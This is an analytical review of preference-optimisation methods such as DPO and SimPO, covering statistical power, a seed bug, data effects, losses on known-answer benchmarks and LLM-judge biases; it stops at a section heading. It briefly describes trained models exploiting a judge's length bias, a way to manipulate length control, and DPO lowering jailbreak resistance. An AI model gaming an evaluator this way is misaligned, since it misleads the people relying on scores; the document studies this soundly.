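With five runs per group and an effect size of d = 0.8, the t-test's noncentrality parameter is 1.26. The Bonferroni correction requires p < 0.0026, which with so few runs means t has to exceed 4.3. The experiment would therefore detect such a difference only 2 to 3% of the time. Li puts the power at 80%, but it would be only 20% even without the correction.

The table gives the approximate power for larger effects, assuming that every method varies as much between runs as DPO did.

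| True effect d | Gain in points | Power at p < 0.0026 | Power at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 2 to 3% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 3.4 | 11% | 55% |
| 2.5 | 5.7 | 44% | 93% |
| 3.4 | 7.7 | 80% | over 99% |

A variant would need a true advantage of nearly eight points over DPO to have a good chance of passing, and most papers on new losses claim much less. Li also equates d = 0.8 with a gain of one point, which would require a standard deviation of 1.25 points between runs. DPO's standard deviation was 2.27, which puts the power to detect a one-point gain at about 1%.

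ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, but a confidence interval with the same correction runs from about −2 to +10. The test therefore doesn't rule out ORPO being slightly worse than DPO or much better.

Li would have needed about 50 seeds per method, or 1,000 runs for all 20, to detect an effect of d = 0.8 with 80% power under the corrected threshold. Testing fewer variants would have required fewer runs. Splitting the same 100 runs between DPO and a single rival would have removed the need for a correction and given about 98% power to detect d = 0.8.

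Another of Li's results suggests that real differences went undetected. In the three-seed comparison at 1.5B, all three IPO runs scored above all three DPO runs, with an average lead of 3.2 points. In the five-seed comparison, IPO led by 2.6 points. Neither result would remain significant after correction for 19 comparisons, but together they make it doubtful that IPO and DPO are equal in this setting. They also fit poorly with Li's estimate that the choice of loss changes scores by about one point. At 7B, DPO may have had the advantage, as it led IPO by 2.5 points.

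Li did not tune the variants separately, and argues that doing so would be unlikely to change the conclusion. SimPO's β is a reason to doubt this, because Gorbatovski and colleagues raised ORPO's score by several points just by giving it a tunable β, though on a different model and test.

### Seeds that had no effect

Li discovered that changing the seed had no effect in many of the runs. In distributed training, a sampler decides the order in which the model sees the training examples. The sampler in PyTorch, the software library Li used, has a default seed of zero, and Li's code did not replace it with the run's seed. SFT and preference runs that differed only in seed were therefore identical. For example, DPO scored 51.18 at 1.5B with each of three seeds.

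After correcting the bug, Li retrained five methods at 1.5B:

| Method | Score before the fix | Scores after the fix | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90, 55.19, 53.98 | 54.36 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54, 52.16, 52.01 | 52.24 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33, 53.22, 48.90 | 51.15 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58, 49.43, 48.22 | 49.08 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85, 38.06, 41.09 | 38.67 |

The methods ranked in the same order, but the old scores for DPO and SimPO were higher than any of their new ones. A single run had overstated SimPO's average by almost five points. The three identical results could have made the score look perfectly stable.

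According to Li, 12 of the 20 variants ended training with exactly the same loss under all five seeds, which suggests that their seeds had no effect either. Identical training should produce identical models, which should give the same answers when they always choose the most probable token. Yet accuracy differs between seeds for all 20 variants, with standard deviations from 0.60 to 5.13 points.

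Something other than the training seed must have varied for at least 12 variants. It could have been the evaluation hardware or software, or the loss values and accuracies may have come from different runs. The paper does not explain what varied, so it is unclear whether the standard deviations measure random variation in training at all, and the significance tests depend on them. DPO's standard deviation was 2.27 points in the comparison of variants but only 0.61 in the corrected three-seed runs.

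The evidence that DPO becomes less stable at 3B is even weaker, since it comes from two runs, which scored 16.45 and 12.43. Li reports a standard deviation of 2.01, which is half the difference between the scores. The usual formula for a sample standard deviation gives 2.84, but two runs are too few for a reliable estimate with any formula. The score of 16.45 is also identical to the one from before the fix, so it may be from the old run.

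Li did not repeat the 7B experiments after finding the bug, so the ranking at that size still depends on one distinct run per method. SimPO led DPO by 2.0 points at 7B under strict matching. The choice of test problems alone gives this difference a standard error of 1.4 points if the two models' results are treated as independent, or 1.0 if they have a correlation of 0.5. Variation between training runs would add to this error, so first place at 7B could easily be due to luck.

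### What other experiments found with repeated seeds

The gain from preference optimisation can be much more stable than the difference between two preference losses. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train a model that reconstructs a text from a language model's internal activations. Another model then answered questions from the reconstruction, and a judge graded the answers. Across five seeds, DPO raised the score for the gist of the text by an average of 8.9 points on a 100-point scale and the score for details by 7.0, and the standard deviations of these gains were 1.0 and 0.9 points.

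Each gain is the difference between a DPO model and the SFT model from the same seed. This removes random variation that the two models share, much as comparing models on the same prompts removes variation due to the prompts. The average gist gain is about 20 times its standard error, so five seeds were plenty.

The reconstructions may well contain more of the original meaning after DPO, but stable results across seeds do not show that the judge was right. The language model that graded the final answers had also supplied most of the reward used to choose the training pairs. In a single related run, a fixed rule measured the overlap of names and numbers between the reconstruction and the original, which hardly changed (23.2 before DPO and 22.8 after). The share of highly repetitive outputs rose from 0.8% to 4.6%.

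Repeating training with different seeds can also support a claim that one loss beats another. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a variant called CU-DPO, using three training runs of each. The seed changed the order of the data, the sampling of pairs and the starting weights of one added layer. CU-DPO led by 3.9 to 4.6 points, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5. Even with a standard deviation of 0.5, a lead of 3.9 points is more than nine standard errors. Luck in training is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the result is a possible exception to Li's finding that no variant beats DPO. But the variant's own developers reported the result, so independent replication with equally careful tuning would make it more convincing.

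Some experiments use several seeds without repeating the training. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), five seeds changed only the random sampling of answers to mathematics problems. Across these seeds, the standard deviation of one DPO model's scores ranged from 0.36 points on one benchmark to 3.95 on another. The paper correctly describes its confidence intervals as a check on sampling.

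Averages can also hide important differences. In *CaveBench*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can tell from pictures taken inside a simulated apparatus which controls someone has operated. The questions cover one to six steps, and an answer counts as correct only if every step is correct. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with SFT and then applied DPO, SimPO or KTO to the trained model.

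| Method | One step | Three steps | Four steps | Five steps | Six steps | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.9 | 47.5 | 35.0 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 43.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | 86.3 | 69.0 | 52.5 | 29.0 | 30.5 | 56.5 |
| SFT, then SimPO | 86.8 | 65.8 | 56.0 | 32.5 | 31.8 | 57.2 |
| SFT, then KTO | 86.3 | 68.0 | 38.2 | 15.8 | 14.5 | 49.1 |

KTO scored 49.1 over all questions, modestly above SFT's 43.7. It matched DPO on one-step questions but scored less than half as high on six-step ones. Its six-step score was also 5.5 points below the SFT model's, although with 200 questions that difference is only about 1.5 standard errors without pairing. The 16-point gap between KTO and DPO on six-step questions is about four standard errors.

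Lin and colleagues suggest that KTO's training may have favoured judgements that look right for a single step without making the whole sequence consistent. The difference in training data may also have contributed, since KTO was trained on 5,475 individually labelled answers and the other two methods on 1,076 pairs.

SimPO's six-step score is an average of two seeds. KTO's scores must include averages as well, because each of the 200 four-step questions is worth half a percentage point, so a single run can't score 38.2%. The same average could come from two KTO models that both got worse at long sequences, or from one that failed badly and another that did about as well as SFT. The first would be a weakness of the method in this setting, while the second would be instability, which a developer could avoid by training twice and keeping the better model.

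### Changing the preference data

Changing the preference data can have a larger effect than changing the algorithm. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 2 13B, an open SFT model, with DPO on 14 preference datasets separately. They tested each resulting model on 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The average score was 56.8 before preference training. Afterwards it ranged from 51.5 with the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes to 61.0 with UltraFeedback.

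The low end of this range mostly reflects a fall in the safety score, from 91.8 to 58.1, after training on the Arena data. Ivison and colleagues suspect that Arena's volunteer voters tend to prefer more toxic answers. Without the two Arena datasets, the range narrows to 4.8 points. More data did not necessarily help. SHP-2 has 500,000 comparisons taken from the web, compared with about 61,000 in UltraFeedback, but training on it left the average almost unchanged at 56.9.

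PPO, the reinforcement-learning method, had a higher average than DPO on all five datasets where both were tested, but only by 0.7 points overall. DPO's average varied by 6.3 points across the same five datasets. Labelling UltraFeedback with the average of scores for separate qualities, instead of one overall score, raised DPO's average by 0.7 points, as much as switching to PPO did.

PPO's small lead combined gains and losses on different tasks:

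| Kind of test | PPO's average lead over DPO |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

PPO beat DPO at coding on every dataset. On truthfulness, DPO led on four datasets, by 8.0 points on one of them, but PPO led by 2.2 points on UltraFeedback. Many later papers used only UltraFeedback, the one dataset that reversed the truthfulness ranking. These experiments used a model based on Llama 2, so the exact effect sizes may not apply to current models.

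Changing how researchers form preference pairs can alter a ranking even when the prompts stay the same. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts in two ways. The first used one preferred and one rejected answer per prompt, and the second paired the preferred answer with three rejected ones. They call the second version "multiple datasets", although the additional answers came from the same collection.

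| Method and data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one rejected answer | 41.2 | 37.5 | 33.9 |
| DPO, three rejected answers | 43.3 | 38.0 | 30.1 |
| SimPO, one rejected answer | 50.1 | 45.2 | 27.7 |
| SimPO, three rejected answers | 45.7 | 41.6 | 27.5 |

With the extra rejected answers, SimPO's length-controlled score fell by 4.4 points and DPO's rose by 2.1, so SimPO's lead shrank from 8.9 points to 2.4. Wang and colleagues suggest that SimPO does worse with more varied answers because it has no reference model to stabilise it. This is plausible, but the best learning rate or number of passes may also have changed, since using three rejected answers triples the number of pairs and makes every preferred answer appear three times. Wang and colleagues' own variant of SimPO, whose loss treats the extra answers differently, improved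 from 51.2 to 55.2 on the larger data.

In another test, swapping the preferred and rejected answers in 40% of the pairs lowered SimPO's length-controlled score from 50.1 to 46.9, a smaller drop than adding correctly labelled rejected answers caused. The model had scored 26.0 before preference training, so most of SimPO's gain remained.

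## Whether judged gains appear on tests with known answers

SimPO still gained on AlpacaEval 2 despite mislabelled training pairs, but only a judge had measured that gain. A ground-truth benchmark scores answers against an answer key or a fixed rule, so it can check whether a model with a higher win rate also knows more facts, solves more problems or follows instructions more exactly.

### What DPO did to three models on SOS-Bench

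Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing ground-truth benchmarks into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 test items in three areas. World knowledge has 22,550 items and covers mathematics, coding and reasoning as well as facts. Instruction following has only 740 items. Safety has 129,090, including harmful requests and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

They took three SFT models, each trained on a different instruction dataset, and trained them further with DPO on UltraFeedback.

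| SFT data | Stage | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-SFT-Mix | SFT | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| | Change | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | SFT | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| | Change | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | SFT | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
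| | SFT, then DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |
| | Change | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

The 95% intervals are about ±0.5 points for each knowledge score, ±3.5 for instruction following and ±0.3 for safety. If the errors are independent, the interval for a difference is √2 times as wide, or about ±0.7, ±5 and ±0.4 points. All three drops in knowledge scores exceed 0.7 points. None of the changes in instruction following comes close to 5 points, so 740 items were too few to show whether DPO helped there. In safety, Magpie's gain of 5.0 points is far above the 0.4-point margin, UltraChat's 0.6 is just above it, and Tulu's 0.4 is right at the margin.

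The UltraChat safety gain may also be a copying error. An appendix table gives the DPO model's safety score as 46.8, which would be a loss of 1.1, and lists 48.5 as an IPO model's score. The same table gives the SFT model's Arena-Hard score as 4.4 instead of 9.2.

Each result comes from a single training run, but in all three cases the knowledge score fell while the judged score rose. The sizes of the changes are harder to compare, because a new answering style can improve a model's chances of winning on every Arena-Hard prompt, while accuracy rises only when a wrong answer becomes right.

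Feuer and colleagues caution that different preference data or a different loss function could change the result. They also cite earlier work that found such declines in performance only in small models, and leave the effect of model size to later research.

### SimPO's own results in knowledge and mathematics

The SimPO paper's appendix reports a similar check, in which Meng and colleagues ran their models on six tests. Three of these were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects; TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods; and GSM8K, which has mathematics problems. The other three cover science questions and everyday reasoning.

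| Setting | Model | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | SFT | 60.1 | 40.4 | 28.1 | 57.3 |
| | DPO | 58.5 | 53.1 | 21.8 | 59.2 |
| | SimPO | 59.2 | 50.7 | 22.2 | 59.3 |
| Mistral-Instruct | SFT | 60.4 | 66.8 | 40.5 | 65.5 |
| | DPO | 60.5 | 66.7 | 40.3 | 65.9 |
| | SimPO | 60.5 | 68.4 | 35.3 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3-Base | SFT | 64.9 | 45.3 | 46.3 | 62.3 |
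| | DPO | 64.3 | 53.5 | 38.7 | 63.5 |
| | SimPO | 64.0 | 59.5 | 31.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | SFT | 67.1 | 51.7 | 68.7 | 66.9 |
| | DPO | 66.9 | 59.0 | 49.8 | 65.9 |
| | SimPO | 65.6 | 60.7 | 50.7 | 65.3 |

On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO scored 3.8 to 6.4 points higher than DPO in these settings. Its average across the six tests ranged from 0.6 points below DPO's to 0.1 above.

Scores fell most in mathematics. On Llama-3-Instruct, DPO and SimPO both lowered the GSM8K score by 18 to 19 points. SimPO scored lower than DPO by 7.1 points on Llama-3-Base and 5.1 points on Mistral-Instruct. These gaps are too large to attribute to the choice of problems, because with 1,319 problems the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1.9 points if the scores are treated as independent. The two methods scored about the same in the other two settings.

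Meng and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the training data, the settings and the format of the test prompts. They also cite earlier work showing that a preference loss can widen the gap between two answers without making the preferred one more probable. This could be especially harmful in mathematics, where a right and a wrong solution may differ by a single token.

The four methods that include some SFT in their loss (CPO, ORPO and two older ranking losses, RRHF and SLiC-HF) avoided most of the damage. In both Llama settings, all four finished no more than about four points below the starting model on GSM8K, and some finished above it. But they also had the four lowest AlpacaEval 2 scores of the nine preference methods. Adding an SFT term to SimPO on the relabelled Llama-3-Instruct pairs likewise raised GSM8K from 55.7 to 64.1 and lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from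 53.7 to 41.4.

After users complained that the released SimPO models had become worse at specific skills, Meng and colleagues retrained Llama-3-Instruct at lower learning rates. They tested these models without worked examples, so the scores are not comparable with those above.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
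| SimPO, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, learning rate 10⁻⁶ (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

A developer who chose by AlpacaEval 2 alone would pick the last model, which lost 21 points in mathematics. Training at half that model's learning rate kept about two thirds of the judged gain, and the loss of 1.5 points on GSM8K is within the error. Preference optimisation therefore did not have to cause the large loss, which came with the last nine points of win rate.

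The MMLU score may have fallen because training made the model worse at reaching or presenting an answer in the required way, while leaving most of its knowledge intact. Without worked examples, the model scored 6.8 points below the starting model. When what appears to be the same released model was given five worked examples first, it scored 66.5, about half a point below the starting model's 67.1.

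Google's Gemma 2 showed almost no trade-off. SimPO raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 51.1 to 72.4, while GSM8K went from 87.4 to 88.0 and MMLU from 72.7 to 72.2. Changing the learning rate made little difference. Meng and colleagues could not explain why Gemma's results differed so much from Llama's. DPO on the same model scored 67.8 on AlpacaEval 2, 88.5 on GSM8K and 72.2 on MMLU, so here too SimPO's advantage over DPO appeared only in judged answers.

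### A comparison in which known-answer scores rose

Preference optimisation can also substantially improve scores on tests with known answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can learn from pairs in which even the preferred answer is no better than its own. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly trained chat model. For about 265,000 prompts, they labelled the answer from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as preferred and the answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as rejected. They hypothesised that the model can learn how to improve from the difference between the two answers, the "delta".

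They tested DPO and SimPO on the same data with 11 benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 is the only judged one.

| Test | What it measures | SFT | DPO | SimPO | SimPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge | 66.1 | 69.4 | 67.8 | −1.6 |
| PopQA | Knowledge | 29.6 | 31.7 | 31.1 | −0.6 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 31.2 | 42.6 | 40.6 | −2.0 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 76.0 | 83.4 | 81.8 | −1.6 |
| IFEval | Instruction following | 71.3 | 78.6 | 77.8 | −0.8 |
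| BBH | Reasoning | 69.2 | 69.4 | 70.6 | +1.2 |
| DROP | Reasoning | 61.2 | 62.0 | 61.4 | −0.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 46.8 | 57.7 | 57.9 | +0.2 |
| HumanEval | Coding | 86.2 | 84.4 | 86.0 | +1.6 |
| HumanEval+ | Coding | 79.8 | 81.7 | 82.6 | +0.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Judged chat | 12.2 | 36.1 | 28.4 | −7.7 |
| Average | | 57.2 | 63.4 | 62.4 | −1.0 |

SimPO trailed DPO by one point on average, but 0.7 of that point came from AlpacaEval 2, the kind of test SimPO was known for doing well on. On the ten tests with known answers, it trailed by only 0.3 points on average and led on four.

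The learning rates may explain this reversal. Geng and colleagues tried 32 combinations of settings for SimPO, but none used a learning rate above 3 × 10⁻⁷, the lowest that Meng and colleagues had searched. The Llama-3-Instruct results suggest that low rates lower the win rate somewhat but help preserve mathematics performance, which would fit the reversal. The starting models and data also differ, so this is only a possible explanation.

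DPO raised nine of the ten ground-truth scores, and the average gain across all ten was 4.4 points. This conflicts with the losses of knowledge on SOS-Bench. The training data may partly explain the difference. Geng and colleagues found pairs for mathematics and coding prompts in which the larger Qwen model was right and the smaller one wrong, so some of the labels directly rewarded correct answers.

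UltraFeedback alone probably doesn't explain the problem. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues removed the answers of stronger models from UltraFeedback and used the remaining pairs to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. Its scores rose slightly, from 71.8 to 72.0 on MMLU and from 83.7 to 83.9 on GSM8K. Whether a model loses knowledge during DPO seems to depend on the combination of starting model, pairs and training settings.

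### How an average hides opposite changes

On Llama-3-Base, SimPO raised the average across six tests by 1.1 points, but the model became much worse at arithmetic, with its GSM8K score falling by 14.8 points. A 14.1-point rise on TruthfulQA almost offset that loss, and the small rise in the average came mostly from science questions.

The average also excludes safety, which Geng and colleagues measured with six tests separate from their 11 benchmarks. The DPO model in the table refused openly harmful requests about as often as before (96.3 against 96.2), but its resistance to jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, fell from 90.1 to 74.7. They suspect the training pairs, because the 3-billion Qwen model, whose answers were treated as "preferred", was itself easier to jailbreak than the smaller one. Training on the standard Tülu 3 preference data also lowered jailbreak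 resistance, to 79.1.

Large collections have a further weakness, because big tests can drown out small ones. The intervals in Feuer and colleagues' results are about as wide as they would be if every item in an area counted equally. If so, BBQ, a test of social bias with 58,500 items, makes up 45% of the safety score. StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests, has 310 items. A model could drop 50 points on StrongREJECT and lose only

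$$50 \times \frac{310}{129{,}090} \approx 0.12$$

points of safety, which is less than the margin of error.

### Human preference as a separate target

Defenders of judged benchmarks can reply that these benchmarks were never meant to measure knowledge or mathematics. Preference optimisation trains a model to give answers that people prefer, and much of what people ask for, such as a tactful email or a clear explanation, has no answer key. On this view, a model that knows as much as before but explains it better has improved, and GSM8K is the wrong test for that improvement.

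The reply justifies a claim that people will like a model's answers, provided the judge predicts what people like. It doesn't justify the broader claims of better reasoning, more accurate responses or less harm that Feuer and colleagues found in abstracts of papers relying mainly on judged benchmarks. Known-answer tests are more direct evidence for those claims.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests separately whether reward models and language-model judges choose the answers people prefer and whether they choose correct ones. The preference test uses 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena. To test correctness, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each of 2,555 prompts whose answers a program could check. They then measured how often a judge prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one by the same model, where guessing would succeed half the time.

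| Judge and instructions | MATH | MMLU-Pro | Coding | Instruction following | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, Arena-Hard instructions | 86% | 81% | 54% | 58% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5, AlpacaEval instructions | 63% | 66% | 52% | 57% | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Arena-Hard instructions | 81% | 71% | 54% | 56% | 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini, AlpacaEval instructions | 64% | 57% | 52% | 56% | 56% |

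These judges were often not much better than chance, so a model could give more correct answers without its win rate rising much. The Arena-Hard instructions, which tell the judge to work out its own answer first, helped a great deal in mathematics but hardly at all in coding. The judges date from 2024 and the pairs were deliberately difficult, so current judges may do better.

Frick and colleagues assume that an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. If so, raters will prefer an incorrect answer mainly when they can't tell which answer is correct or don't check, which is also when users most need the answer to be right.

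### What correlations between benchmarks can show

Another defence of judged benchmarks is that they rank models much as people do. Feuer and colleagues compared the scores of eight leading models on four leaderboards. LiveBench and HELM are collections of tests with known answers. The intervals in the table are approximate and come from the standard formula for a correlation over eight models.

| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
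|---|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.94 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 | −0.30 to 0.89 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 | −0.42 to 0.86 |

The ground-truth tests agree closely with each other, as do the judge and the human voters, but agreement between the two groups looks weaker. Eight models are too few to establish much more than that. For example, the data are compatible with a true correlation of 0.8 between HELM and Arena-Hard. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to compare at least ten models, and notes that even with fifteen, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.27 when the true value is near zero. With eight, the standard error is about 0.38.

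The correlations depend on which models are compared, as well as how many. In a different comparison, *LiveBench* (2024) reports correlations of 0.91 with Chatbot Arena and 0.88 with Arena-Hard, far above the 0.65 and 0.51 in the table.

*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) provides stronger evidence for judged benchmarks. It compares several benchmarks with Chatbot Arena's ranking of 23 models, which is based on human votes and adjusted for style. The rank correlation with this ranking was 0.905 for Arena-Hard but only 0.746 for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. The benchmarks generally agreed with the votes less well than they had when they were released.

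IFEval, which uses fixed rules to check whether a model has followed formatting instructions, reached 0.919. It has no judge and was not designed to predict human preferences. Its high score suggests that when models differ widely in ability, almost any sensible test will rank them in roughly the same order. Such agreement helps people choose between a weak model and a strong one, but it is easy for a benchmark to achieve.

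In the published scores, this result depends on the range of models compared. Among the ten models that voters ranked highest, Arena-Hard's correlation with the votes drops to 0.34 and IFEval's to 0.41. Among the other thirteen, whose Arena-Hard scores range from 16 to 70, Arena-Hard's correlation is 0.86. The low figures are imprecise because they come from only ten models, but a fall is expected when the range of models is narrower.

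### Why this does not carry over to two fine-tunes

Suppose a model's score on each of two benchmarks is the sum of a general quality q, which both measure, and a part that belongs to that benchmark alone. The separate part includes noise as well as real peculiarities, such as a judge's taste for headings. If the separate parts are unrelated and have the same variance U, the correlation between the benchmarks is

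$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + U}$$

Suppose the separate parts have a standard deviation of 5 points. For a varied group of models whose general quality has a standard deviation of 15 points, r = 225 / (225 + 25) = 0.90. For fine-tunes of one model, whose general quality has a standard deviation of only about 2 points, r = 4 / (4 + 25) = 0.14. If scores are normally distributed, the same benchmarks would rank two randomly chosen models in the same order 86% of the time in the first group and 54% in the second, close to the 50% expected by chance.

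With fine-tunes, the separate parts may not even be unrelated. If the same change in training improves an answer's style and damages its arithmetic, the correlation can become negative. In the SimPO comparison, nine preference methods started from the same model in each setting. Ranking them by AlpacaEval 2 score and by GSM8K score gives these correlations:

| Setting | Rank correlation of AlpacaEval 2 with GSM8K |
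|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | −0.25 |
| Mistral-Instruct | −0.47 |
| Llama-3-Base | −0.73 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | −0.85 |

With nine methods, a correlation must be above about 0.7 or below about −0.7 to be significant, so only the two Llama results are. They largely reflect the difference between methods with and without an SFT term. The pattern also doesn't hold on every test. On Llama-3-Instruct, the nine methods ranked in nearly the same order on AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA, with a correlation of 0.92, but on Llama-3-Base the correlation was −0.13.

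In a smaller example in their appendix, Feuer and colleagues compared five preference losses applied to the UltraChat model. IPO had the highest Arena-Hard score, 15.7, and the lowest knowledge score, 21.3. KTO and ORPO had the two lowest Arena-Hard scores and the two highest knowledge scores. The rank correlation between the two scores is −0.9, although several of the differences in knowledge are within the error. ORPO, the only loss that did not lower the knowledge score, lowered the safety score from 47.9 to 43.1, so none of the five improved on the SFT model in every area.

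The same problem affects benchmarks for reward models. Frick and colleagues trained the same language model separately with several reward models and let Chatbot Arena users vote on the results. Among the best reward models, those that scored higher on RewardBench, then the main benchmark for reward models, tended to produce language models that users rated lower.

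## What happens when the benchmark or its judge is changed

When a model improves on a judged benchmark but not in mathematics, researchers can't tell from the two scores why the judge rated its answers higher. To investigate, they can keep the model fixed and change the test by correcting the score for a suspected bias, editing the answers, or giving the same answers to another judge.

### How length control works

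To correct AlpacaEval 2's scores for length, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win on } x) = \sigma\Big(A + B\tanh\frac{\Delta_x}{s} + C\gamma_x\Big)$$

A is the model's general advantage over the baseline. Δ_x is how much longer the model's answer to instruction x is, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and B measures how strongly length sways the judge. The tanh function levels off, so making a long answer even longer adds little. In the last term, γ_x stands for the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and C for how much that difficulty affects the comparison. Setting every Δ_x to zero, as if each answer were as long as the baseline's, and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate:

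$$100 \times \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(A + C\gamma_x)\big]$$

Dubois and colleagues estimate γ_x once from all the models on the leaderboard and fit A, B and C separately for each model, so adding a new model does not change the old scores.

For example, GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to give as much detail as possible. Length control reduced this to 51.6%. If all instructions were alike, the expression inside σ would be the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). This is 0.588 for the raw score and 0.064 for the length-controlled score, and the regression attributes the difference of 0.524 to length. If the detailed answers were all one standard deviation longer, tanh(1) would be 0.76 and B would be 0.524 / 0.76 = 0.69.

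The table shows how instructions to be concise or detailed changed the scores of four models.

| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: detailed | Raw: gap | Length-controlled: concise | Length-controlled: detailed | Length-controlled: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 9.4 | 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 | 33.8 | 12.2 |
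| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 | 30.3 | 12.1 |

After the length correction, Mixtral's scores for concise and detailed answers are nearly the same, but GPT-4-0613's still differ by 12.2 points, down from 13.8. One sentence in the prompt could therefore change a length-controlled score by more than SimPO's largest lead over DPO in the original comparison.

Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, because a detailed answer can contain useful information that a concise one leaves out. The regression can't fully separate useful detail from padding, so if a model writes longer answers when it has more to say, the regression will remove part of that benefit as length bias.

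Length control particularly affected models trained on preferences. A Mistral model that the company Snorkel trained with DPO fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places on the leaderboard. GPT-4-0613, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained twenty places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias towards longer answers.

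The length correction can itself be manipulated. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where the answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set of answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but a simple version of the regression raised the score to 25.9% because it treated the losses as an effect of length. Limiting the size of the length coefficient, B, lowered the score to 12.2%.

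Length control also leaves other biases in place, including a judge's tendency to score lists and its own answers too highly. Analysts could add these features to the regression, but only once someone has identified and measured them. Factual errors that the judge misses would still not lower a model's score.

### Editing the answers

Feuer and colleagues tested what a judge penalises by editing the Arena-Hard answers of their highest-scoring model, the Magpie model trained with DPO. They told GPT-4o-mini, which was also the judge, to rewrite the answers to be sarcastic, concise or bland while keeping every factual claim. For another version, the researchers changed one important fact in each answer, such as by turning a condition that always holds into one that never does. The last column of the table applies each loss to a model with a win rate of 40%.

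| Change to every answer | Share of the score lost | A 40% win rate would become |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic tone | 96% | 1.6% |
| Concise wording | 63% | 14.8% |
| One factual error | 13% | 34.8% |
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% | 36.8% |

The edits differ in size. Sarcasm changes the whole answer, whereas the factual error may affect one sentence of a long and otherwise correct reply. Many people would also reject an obnoxious answer, and no human raters graded the edited versions, so the experiment doesn't show how far the judge's weighting of tone and accuracy differs from theirs. A stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini might have detected more of the errors.

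Still, the results show that such a score is a weak safeguard against inaccuracy. A training method could introduce an error into every answer and still raise the score by making the style more appealing.

Conciseness lowered scores partly because this version of Arena-Hard has no length control. In Dubois and colleagues' experiment, telling GPT-4 Turbo to be concise lowered its raw score by 54% but its length-controlled score by only 16%. That experiment used different judges, prompts and edits, but length control would probably have recovered much of the loss on Arena-Hard too.

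### Whether style determines the overall score

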